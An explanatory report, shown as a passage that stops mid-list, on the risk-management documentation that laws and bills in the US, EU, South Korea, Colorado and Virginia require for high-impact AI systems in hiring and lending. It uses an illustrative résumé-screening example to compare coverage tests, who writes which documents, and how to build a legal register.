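# Risk-Management Documentation Required by Law for High-Impact AI Systems

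## What the laws ask for and where they stand

Risk-management documentation is the written record of how an organisation finds, measures and controls the risks of an AI system. Legislators in South Korea, the European Union, Colorado and Virginia have voted to require some form of it for systems that decide, or strongly shape, whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. South Korean law and the main federal bill in the United States call such systems "high-impact", while European law calls them "high-risk". The duties fall on developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them, such as employers or banks.

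Most of the record is ordinary company paperwork. It typically includes an AI policy, a description of the system and the people it affects, a register of each risk's cause, severity and owner, test results, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is in use. The statutes specify what subjects the record must cover but mostly don't prescribe its format.

An example shows what the record is for. A vendor sells a résumé-screening model to an employer that receives 20,000 applications a year. (Both companies are fictional, and their figures, here and in later sections, are illustrative.) The model scores each résumé, and recruiters read from the top of the ranking down. An applicant near the bottom receives only a rejection, without the score or any indication of whether the model marks people down for a gap in employment. The employer could find that out by comparing applicants, but it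 did not build the model and may not know what to look for. The vendor knows how it trained the model but has never seen the employer's applicants. By the time an inspector arrives two years later, the vendor may have replaced the model.

Documentation requirements can address all of these gaps, at least in principle. Someone has to look for the problem with employment gaps before the first applicant is rejected, the vendor has to share what it knows, and the inspector has a dated record to read. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency among the risks that the rules for high-risk systems address. Bias in particular usually becomes visible only across thousands of decisions, so a right to complain about one's own case cannot replace a record of the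 whole. However, a company can write a tidy file about a bad model, and paperwork costs money. Complaints about the burden were a major reason Colorado's first law failed.

### The NIST framework

American drafting on the subject leans heavily on one voluntary document. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on January 26, 2023. The framework itself binds nobody. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), sorts the work into four functions, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, describes in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*:

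- Govern covers the organisation's overall policies and its culture around AI.
- Map covers the setting of a particular system, with its risks and possible benefits.
- Measure covers the assessment of those risks, in numbers where possible.
- Manage covers what the organisation then does: which risks it treats first, and how.

For the employer in the example, governing might mean deciding who may buy hiring software and who can switch it off. Mapping would show that many applicants are returning from parental leave. Measuring would show how often the model ranks them low compared with other applicants of similar experience. Managing would mean deciding to have recruiters reread those résumés or to send the model back to the vendor.

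The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them phrased as outcomes to achieve. Under Govern 1.1, for instance, the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements on AI. NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and do not have to follow a fixed order. But a statute needs something closer to a checklist, because a regulator has to be able to tell whether a report is complete.

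NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### The contents list of S. 3312

The fullest attempt to turn the framework into law is a bill that Congress never passed. Senator John Thune, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced S. 3312, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), on November 15, 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the whole text, including the short title, and on December 18, 2024 reported the new version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). Section 203(a)(2) of the reported text lists, in four parts, (A) to (D), what a deployer of a high-impact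 system would have had to put in a "transparency report" to the Secretary of Commerce.

Part (A) covers the deployer's organisation-wide policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. The deployer must explain how it understands, manages and documents its legal duties on AI, and how it builds the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, security and explainability, into its policies. It must also set out a method for deciding how much risk-management work is needed, given its risk tolerance (the amount of a given risk it will accept), and describe the policies and controls through which it runs the whole process. An employer with six AI systems could write most of this part once and use it for all six.

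Part (B) covers the individual system. The deployer describes how it established the context of use, what the system can do, its intended uses and goals, and the costs and benefits it expects. It also shows how it mapped risks and benefits "for each system component". In the résumé example, the components might be the parser that turns an uploaded file into text, the model that scores the text, and the screen on which recruiters see the ranking. Mapping each component matters because a parser that garbles two-column résumés can shut out a good applicant even if the scoring model is sound.

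Part (C) covers measurement. The deployer names its methods and metrics, explains how it evaluates systems for the trustworthy characteristics, and describes how it tracks risks over time. It must also say how it gathers feedback on whether the measurements work. For example, an employer might check the model every quarter against recruiters' own ratings. If recruiters see the model's score before rating candidates, the score can influence their ratings and make the model look more accurate than it is.

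In Part (D), "allocation of risk resources", the deployer explains how it ranks and responds to risks, how it planned its strategies for increasing benefits and reducing harm, how it manages risks and benefits generally, and how it monitors the measures it has taken, including plans for response, recovery and communication.

The whole list is NIST's framework turned into headings, as a comparison with NIST's text shows.

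| Item in section 203(a)(2) of S. 3312 (2024) | NIST category | Difference from NIST's wording |
|---|---|---|
| (A)(i) Policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks | Govern 1 | None of substance |
| (A)(i)(I) Legal and regulatory requirements | Govern 1.1 | None of substance |
| (A)(i)(II) Characteristics of trustworthy AI in policies | Govern 1.2 | Constitutional rights and federal law take the place of fairness and managed bias |
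| (A)(i)(III) Level of risk management, based on risk tolerance | Govern 1.3 | "A methodology" instead of processes, procedures and practices |
| (A)(i)(IV) Transparent policies and controls, based on risk priorities | Govern 1.4 | None of substance |
| (B)(i) Context | Map 1 | None of substance |
| (B)(ii) Capabilities, uses, goals, costs and benefits | Map 3 | No comparison with benchmarks |
| (B)(iii) Risks and benefits of each component | Map 4 | No mention of third-party software and data |
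| (C)(i) Methods and metrics | Measure 1 | Identifying them, without "applied" |
| (C)(ii) Evaluation for trustworthy characteristics | Measure 2 | None of substance |
| (C)(iii) Tracking of risks over time | Measure 3 | None of substance |
| (C)(iv) Feedback on whether measurement works | Measure 4 | None of substance |
| (D)(i) Ranking of risks and response to them | Manage 1 | None of substance |
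| (D)(ii) Strategies to raise benefits and limit harm | Manage 2 | Input from "deployers" instead of all "AI actors" |
| (D)(iii) Management of risks and benefits | Manage 3 | No mention of third parties |
| (D)(iv) Monitoring of risk treatments | Manage 4 | Adds "as applicable" |

Where the wording differs, the bill is usually narrower. The omission of third parties matters most in practice, because the employer in the example bought its model and may have bought the parser from another vendor. The bill partly made up for this by requiring developers to give deployers the information they reasonably needed for the report.

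The list includes twelve of NIST's 19 categories. It omits Map 5, which covers impacts on individuals, groups and communities, an odd gap in a bill about people's access to housing and work. A conscientious deployer would cover those impacts under (B)(iii) anyway, because it is hard to map a risk without asking whom it hurts, but little in the list would have stopped a deployer from writing only about risks to the company. The list also omits the five Govern categories after the first, which include NIST's outcomes on who in the organisation is responsible for what.

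The opening words of part (D) look like a drafting error. NIST describes the Manage function as allocating resources to risks that the organisation has already mapped and measured, but the bill refers to resources "to map and measure risks". Read literally, this would require the deployer to report its resources for finding problems but not those for fixing them. Nearly all of the four sub-items concern action, however, so anyone using the list as a template would be safer recording both.

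Section 203(a)(4) of the bill also referred to the framework. It would have required deployers and developers to "consider" the best practices in the framework's most recent version. This was a light duty, but if the bill had passed, the White House could have changed what companies had to consider by ordering a revision of the framework, without a vote in Congress.

### How the list changed between 2023 and 2024

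The bill as first introduced did not apply this list to high-impact systems. The four parts were in section 206, which covered "critical-impact" systems, a separate class for uses such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Deployers of high-impact systems would have had to provide a simpler report with nine items. They would have stated the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits, and described the data it takes in, their testing before each deployment, and their monitoring and safeguards afterwards. They would also have named any outside AI systems or datasets they relied on. The report would have that included some facts only "if available": the categories of data used in retraining, performance metrics with known limitations, and the ways in which people learn that the system is in use.

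The committee's 2024 text dropped the nine items and gave high-impact deployers the four-part list. It kept the same list for organisations with critical-impact systems, but also required them to show how they dealt with each category through a documented process of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). The high-impact section does not contain this wording.

The later list is longer and more ambitious, but it is unclear whether it would have produced more informative reports. The employer could have answered the 2023 questions in a few pages, from which a reader would have learned what goes into the résumé model, how it was tested and whose model it is. Much of the 2024 list covers an organisation's procedures, which a company can describe in general language that would fit any system it owns. Some of the concrete facts moved into the developer's duties, which required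 the vendor to give the employer an overview of the training data and of known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. But the deployer's list no longer has an item for known limitations, so the employer could have received that information and left it out of a report that still looked complete.

The list of trustworthy characteristics in the 2023 U.S. Senate text ended, as NIST's does, with "fair with harmful bias managed". The committee replaced those words with protection of constitutional rights and compliance with federal law. For hiring, this removes less protection than it seems to, because federal law already forbids employment discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. But an engineer can measure bias and reduce it by degrees, whereas compliance is a legal conclusion, and a company may prefer not to write down the measurements that lead to it.

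The full Senate never voted on S. 3312, which lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, sixteen days after the committee reported the bill. So no organisation has had to file a report under section 203. The list is still useful as a template because it spells out steps, especially on legal requirements and risk tolerance, that the laws in force treat more briefly or leave to the organisation.

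### Which laws bind, and from when

| Law or bill | Status on December 5, 2026 | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | January 22, 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| EU AI Act: listed uses such as hiring and credit | In force, high-risk duties postponed | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products such as medical devices | In force, high-risk duties postponed | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
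| Colorado, act of 2024 (SB 24-205) | Repealed in May 2026 | Never |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Signed May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Virginia, HB 2094 | Vetoed in March 2025 | Never |
| United States, S. 3312 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Never |

South Korea is the only place in the table where duties for high-impact systems already apply. Its AI Basic Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI to create and carry out a risk-management plan, assign people to supervise the system, and keep documents showing what they have done to make it safe and reliable. The Ministry of Science and ICT has promised a grace period of at least one year before it imposes fines. Such a company is already breaking the law if it has no plan, but it does not face a fine before January 22, 2027.

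The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems include a risk-management system and a technical file. For listed uses such as hiring, these duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 gave developers of listed systems sixteen more months and makers of regulated products twelve more.

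In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, EU legislators attribute the delay to late preparation by public bodies. Technical standards and official guidance were behind schedule, and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. The standards matter a great deal for documentation because a company that follows a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, is legally presumed to have met the matching duty. Without one, the vendor of the résumé model has to work out for itself what an adequate risk file looks like, and the authority may disagree. The European Union also cited the risk of a significant rise in costs, and presented its changes as simplification without any loss of protection. That may be right about the duties themselves, but it is harder to accept for applicants, since an employer can use a screening model until December 2027 without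 the safeguards that the original timetable would have brought in.

Under the amended regulation, a developer that lawfully places at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the duties apply may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This exemption could last a long time for a stable product but will be of little use to a vendor that rebuilds its model every year. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027, which leaves developers of hiring and credit systems three months to use it before their duties apply.

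### Colorado's repeal

Colorado went further than any other American state but repealed its law before any company had to comply. The act, signed on May 17, 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year. Developers and deployers would also have owed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects protected groups. Legislators postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block enforcement, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law. The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement temporarily. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed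 the 2024 act.

Industry critics called the requirements unworkable and said the burden would fall hardest on smaller companies, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden. The Trump administration objected to the substance, arguing that duties on algorithmic discrimination endanger American competitiveness and push developers into decisions based on race and sex. A December 2025 executive order had singled out the Colorado act and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The xAI suit raised a similar objection under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause.

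Supporters of the act saw its repeal as a loss of safety rules. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the repeal removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. EPIC also noted that the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

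The constitutional complaint concerned the discrimination duties, not record-keeping as such. But the 2024 act linked the two, because its risk-management programme was meant to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Once legislators gave up that purpose, the programme no longer had a risk to address. They could have applied it to other risks, such as plain error, and S. 3312 shows that a documentation duty need not rest on discrimination alone. They did not, which suggests that the complaint about burden was a separate reason for their decision.

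The new law uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "AI" and "high-risk." It focuses on telling people about decisions and giving them a way to challenge bad ones. Developers must still describe a system's intended use and its known harmful uses, risks and limitations, and deployers must still keep records. In the example, the vendor would document the model's known weaknesses and the employer would keep that document, but the employer would not need its own written assessment of how the model treats its 20,000 applicants. The January 1, 2027 start date also depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by then.

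Virginia's legislature passed a similar measure, HB 2094, in early 2025. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to adopt risk-management policies and complete impact assessments. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden smaller firms and hold back the state's technology industry.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

No federal statute requires private companies in general to write this kind of documentation, and Congress has focused mainly on the dangers of the most advanced models. In September, Thune, Senator Amy Klobuchar and Senator Ted Cruz were negotiating a duty to design such models to guard against catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).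 A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). None of these plans, as their sponsors have described them so far, would bring back the contents list of S. 3312.

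## Which systems are covered and who must write the documentation

For the same hiring model, a company may have to produce a full technical file in Europe but only some notices and records in Colorado. S. 3312 and the laws of South Korea, the European Union and Colorado all cover AI systems used in hiring and lending. They differ on how much a system must influence a decision before any duty applies, and on whether the developer or the deployer writes most of the documentation. An organisation has to settle both points before it starts on the documents.

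### How each law defines a covered system

Under the reported text of S. 3312, a high-impact system is one "specifically deployed to make a decision or substantially replace" human discretion over a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. It must also do so in a way that "poses a significant risk to safety or violates rights" under the Constitution or federal law.

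The U.S. Senate committee defined "significant risk" as the risk of high-impact, severe, high-intensity or long-duration harm to individuals, or a high probability of substantial harm, any one of which is enough. The 2023 version required a combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting harm, which few hiring tools would have met. It also depended on the purpose the system was developed for, whereas the 2024 test depends on what the deployer uses it for.

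The 2023 text covered systems that posed a significant risk to rights or safety, but the committee's 2024 rewrite kept "risk" only for safety and requires an actual violation for rights. Read literally, the bill would cover a résumé-screening model, which doesn't endanger safety in the ordinary sense, only if the model already broke the law. An employer would have to conclude that its model was discriminating before it owed the report that might have revealed the discrimination. The committee can hardly have meant this, since it put employment on the list. Anyone who uses the bill as a template should read "violates" as "risks violating".

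South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a list of fields with a test of impact. The ten named fields are:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- judgements with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
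- the assessment of school pupils

The government can add fields by decree. A system used in any covered field is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Companies must check whether a system qualifies before they offer it, and they may ask the Minister of Science and ICT, who can consult a committee of experts, to confirm the result. This procedure helps companies with borderline products, and neither S. 3312 nor Colorado's act has a comparable one. But the confirmation is reliable only if the company accurately describes how customers will use the system.

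Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Private renting is not on the list, so a tenant-screening model covered by Colorado's act may fall outside the European rules.

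Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning uploaded files into structured text.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
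- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk if its use is on the list. The act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring résumés very likely counts as profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market and show it to the national authority on request.

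Colorado's test is broader in one respect, because the technology doesn't have to be AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score or ranking, that helps to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. A fixed rule that rejects everyone with less than three years' experience could qualify, although it would probably not count as AI under the European definition or that of S. 3312, because it infers nothing. The act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning.

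The technology must also "materially influence" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output does this if it is a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act has large exemptions within these fields. For instance, most health-care organisations subject to federal privacy law owe its main duties only for their own hiring.

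When Colorado wrote its rules, the main dispute was how much more than trivial an output's effect on a decision had to be for the system to be covered. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions of "de minimis" in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, an output was de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it could be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role. A score that counts for a tenth of a hiring decision would probably meet the test for coverage under the first definition but might well fail it under the second. The department adopted the second, which is friendlier to business, in its October draft, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce submission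 that supported the choice.

### Who writes the documentation

Under S. 3312, the deployer would have filed the transparency report, with information from the developer, before using the system and every year after that. Besides the final customer, the bill's definition of a deployer includes any organisation that runs a system for others to use, substantially modifies one, or trains one on new data. The bill sets no minimum amount of data, so a vendor that retrained its model on a client's past hires would also become a deployer.

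A vendor that hosts the model and runs it for employers would also be a deployer. The employer would then be an "end user" and owe no report, as long as the vendor filed one and the employer did not substantially modify the system. If the vendor failed to file, the employer would no longer fit the definition of an end user and might owe a report, so a careful employer would ask to see the vendor's filing.

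In Europe, the provider writes most of the documentation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended act, defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider runs the risk-management system and writes the technical file. A deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep the logs under its control, but it does not write the technical file. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment.

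A customer can become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, it becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules or changes the intended purpose. A vendor that describes its yearly retraining in the original assessment can therefore carry it out without making a substantial modification. An employer that retrains the same model on its own staff records may have to write the whole technical file.

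South Korea's AI act places duties on "AI business operators", which are companies that develop and supply AI and companies that use someone else's AI to offer their own product or service. Both must meet the requirements for high-impact AI, including the risk-management plan. A "user" in the act is whoever receives the product or service. Under that definition, an employer that buys a screening model and runs it only on its own applicants appears to be a user, because it offers AI to nobody, and the vendor would have to write the plan. A recruitment firm that built a screening service on the vendor's model and sold it to employers would need its own plan. "Deployer" is therefore a risky translation for the second kind of operator, since elsewhere the term includes the employer.

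Colorado requires much less documentation and divides the duties between developers and deployers. Developers document the system for deployers, and deployers must notify people and explain adverse decisions. Both must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years. The Colorado General Assembly exempted companies that build a system only for internal use from the developer's duties, so an employer that builds its own hiring model might have no developer documentation. In Europe, the same employer would be both provider and deployer and would have to write the full documentation.

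Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply or use a system. In Colorado, a company that sells a component designed for a covered system counts as a developer, unless someone built the component into that system without the seller's actual knowledge. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would have required a "midstream developer", which builds another company's covered technology into its own product, to obtain the original documentation and pass it on. The department also invited comments on who should carry out the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. The two companies should at least agree in writing on who sends the notices and who keeps the records. However, the act voids clauses that protect either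 side from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination.

### The résumé model under the four tests

In the running example, the employer runs the vendor's résumé-screening model on its own computers. Recruiters stop reading applications once they have enough candidates to interview, so nobody reads those ranked near the bottom. For comparison, we assume that the employer hires in every jurisdiction and that S. 3312 had become law.

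| Law or bill | Recruiters read from the top of the ranking | A recruiter reads every application with the score beside it | Who writes what |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | Covered, if "violates" means "risks violating" | Probably not covered, if the reading is genuine | Employer files the report; vendor supplies information |
| South Korea | Covered | Uncertain; the ministry can confirm | Vendor writes the risk-management plan |
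| EU | Covered | Covered | Vendor writes the technical file; employer keeps logs |
| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this | Vendor documents the model; employer sends notices and keeps records |

The original set-up is easy to classify. When no recruiter reads an application, the ranking has entirely replaced human discretion, which satisfies that part of the test in S. 3312. Hiring is one of the fields named in South Korea's law, and losing the chance of a job because of a score significantly affects a person's rights. The European list includes filtering applications, and the exemption does not apply because the model profiles applicants. In Colorado, the ranking is plainly more than a trivial factor if it determines which applications get read.

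### When a recruiter reads every application

If the employer now has a recruiter read all 20,000 applications, with the model's score at the side of the screen, the European high-risk rules still apply. The model would still profile applicants, so the exemption would not apply even if the score only assisted the recruiter. This makes European law the most predictable of the four on this point, although careful human review does not release an employer from the high-risk rules.

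The answer under S. 3312 probably changes, but the bill never defined "substantially replace". California defines the same phrase in rules that take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, under those rules, a system substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter meets all three conditions, California's rules would not cover the model. The same reading would be sensible for S. 3312, although nothing in the bill required it.

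In South Korea, the employer's change affects only the impact test, since hiring remains a listed field. The vendor could argue that a score no longer has a significant effect when a recruiter reads every application and makes the decision. Relying on this argument without asking the ministry would be unwise. The vendor also sells to other employers, who may still read only the highest-scoring applications, so it cannot base its product's classification on how its most careful customer uses it.

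Colorado has the most detailed rules on when a system materially influences a decision. The state's attorney general adopted them on November 19, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes them at length. A system is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it produces a score or ranking of a person and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. The recruiter in the changed example sees every score, so the presumption applies to every application.

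The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, authority and knowledge of the subject to do so. In a very similar example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list has no such evidence. Staney adds that the rules are not yet final and that a court order in the xAI case has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

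Business groups had disputed an earlier form of the presumption. It applied when the decision-maker had seen the output and made a decision consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* found that this described most résumé-ranking software. Crenshaw objected that the rule confused correlation with causation. A good recruiter and an accurate model will often reach the same result, and the rule would treat that as a sign that the recruiter had followed the model.

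The objection is right that agreement alone cannot show who influenced whom. But the attorney general can't observe how a recruiter decides, and the employer is much better placed to keep evidence of it. The presumption only moves the burden of proof. The employer can meet that burden easily by having recruiters record a judgement before they see the score, which one of the August proposals treated as evidence in the employer's favour. If the score appeared on screen only after the recruiter had rated the application, the employer would have a dated record for each of its 20,000 decisions. In the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, a decision that goes against the score also counts in the employer's favour.

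### Common mistakes

A human reviewer's job title does little to establish that an employer is outside the law, although many employers will assume that having a reviewer is enough. The hours spent on review can show that the employer is covered. For illustration, a recruiter who spends thirty seconds on each of 20,000 applications needs about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks. At five minutes each, the work takes almost 1,700 hours, close to a full working year. An employer that claims a thorough independent review but has paid for four weeks of work will have trouble showing that recruiters had time for it.

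Coverage depends on how a model is used, so it is a mistake to classify the model itself. A recruiter may use the same language model to draft a job advertisement and to rank applicants. The drafting falls largely outside all of these laws, but the ranking is covered or close to it under each of them. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system in Europe, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. In Colorado, the chatbot's maker would generally have no duty to document a use it neither marketed nor licensed, which leaves the employer with a deployer's duties and very little information.

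Vendors cannot avoid coverage simply by disclaiming a high-risk use in the manual. Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider states in its promotional and sales materials as well as in its instructions. A vendor that advertises on its website that its system finds the best candidates cannot escape the requirements by describing the score in the manual as "for information only".

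The last mistake is to decide that a law does not apply without recording the decision. European law requires a provider to keep a record when it claims the Article 6(3) exemption. South Korea requires a company to check in advance whether the law applies, which is hard to prove later without a document. Colorado does not expressly require a record of a finding that the act does not apply, but an employer that relies on rebutting the presumption needs evidence from the time of the decision, which it may be unable to collect later.

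The note usually needs only a page. For the employer in the changed example, it would give the model's version, describe what recruiters see and when, and state the conclusion under each law and the fact it depends on. For Colorado, that fact might be that recruiters rate each application before the score appears, and the note would name the system that stores those ratings. The note should also include the date, the name of the person who decided, and the changes that would require a new decision. For example, a manager could take an afternoon to let recruiters filter by score during a busy month, and the employer would again be rejecting people whose applications nobody had read.

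## Stating the organisation's policies and the legal requirements it must meet

Once an organisation knows which laws cover its systems, it can write the part of the documentation about itself, which lists its legal duties, sets out its rules on AI and names the people in charge of them. It can write most of this before testing any models, so this part is the easiest to produce and the easiest to fill with empty statements.

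S. 3312, a U.S. Senate bill, begins with how the deployer "understands, manages, and documents" its legal and regulatory requirements on AI. The bill doesn't define these verbs, but each plausibly refers to a separate task. Understanding a requirement means working out what it requires of a particular system, managing it means assigning someone to meet it and notice when it changes, and documenting it means keeping the evidence. A legal register can cover all three tasks in one table.

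### Building a legal register

A legal register has one row for each legal duty, with the evidence that the company meets it and the person responsible. The author goes through each law that covers the system and lists every duty separately. "Carry out a data protection impact assessment before using the model" works as a row because the company can produce the assessment as evidence, but "Comply with data protection law" is too broad for any single document to prove.

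The evidence column should list a specific document and where the company keeps it. If the document doesn't exist yet, the company should record that in the row, with a deadline for producing it. The owner needs enough authority to fix a problem, which may include the authority to switch the system off. Each row also needs a review date and, ideally, a list of events that would trigger an earlier review.

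These rows are for the employer that uses the résumé-screening model and hires in every jurisdiction. The owners and review dates are illustrative.

| Law | Duty | Evidence | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Avoid criteria that disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless they are job-related and necessary | Job analysis behind each criterion; comparison of outcomes by group | Head of recruitment | March 1, 2027, and before each new model version |
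| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Assess the impact before using the model; make no solely automated rejections outside the permitted exceptions | Signed impact assessment; records of recruiters' reviews | Head of recruitment, advised by the data protection officer | February 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the model, keep logs for at least six months | Instructions; training records; log archive | Recruitment operations manager | June 1, 2027, six months before the duties apply |
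| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notify applicants, explain adverse decisions, keep records for three years | Dated copies of notices and explanations | Employment counsel | January 4, 2027, and when the court rules in the xAI case |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Probably none for the employer as a "user"; the vendor needs a risk-management plan | Note explaining this reading; vendor's written confirmation | Procurement manager | January 22, 2027, when fines become possible |

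An accurate register would show a gap in the GDPR row, because the employer has no record of a recruiter reviewing the applicants near the bottom of the ranking. Recruiters never reach them, so the ranking alone determines what happens to them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, allowing them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

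The same row lists the head of recruitment as owner, rather than the data protection officer, because the GDPR bars that officer from tasks that create a conflict of interest. An officer who decided how to use the model would later have to judge that decision. The South Korean row mostly records a duty that the employer doesn't have. It belongs in the register because that conclusion depends on an interpretation of the word "user" that someone may need to revisit.

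### Disparate impact in the United States

The Title VII row concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. If an applicant proves such an effect, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the employer can still lose if it refused a workable alternative with a smaller effect.

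Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. Neither step amended the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. Some states also have their own rules. An Illinois law in force since January 1, 2026, for example, forbids employers to use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

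An employer should not delete the row, because the agency's enforcement priorities do not change the employer's legal duties. The row should cite the statute and record the enforcement policy as a comment, since the policy can change much faster than the law.

### Turning trustworthy characteristics into procedures

Part (A) of the S. 3312 list continues with the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which the deployer must build into its policies and procedures. Most of them are adjectives. A company that writes "our models shall be resilient" has not told anyone to do anything. For the employer in the example, the characteristics might lead to rules like these:

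- Validity and reliability: the manager of each type of job approves the scoring criteria before recruiters use them, and someone checks that near-identical résumés get similar scores.
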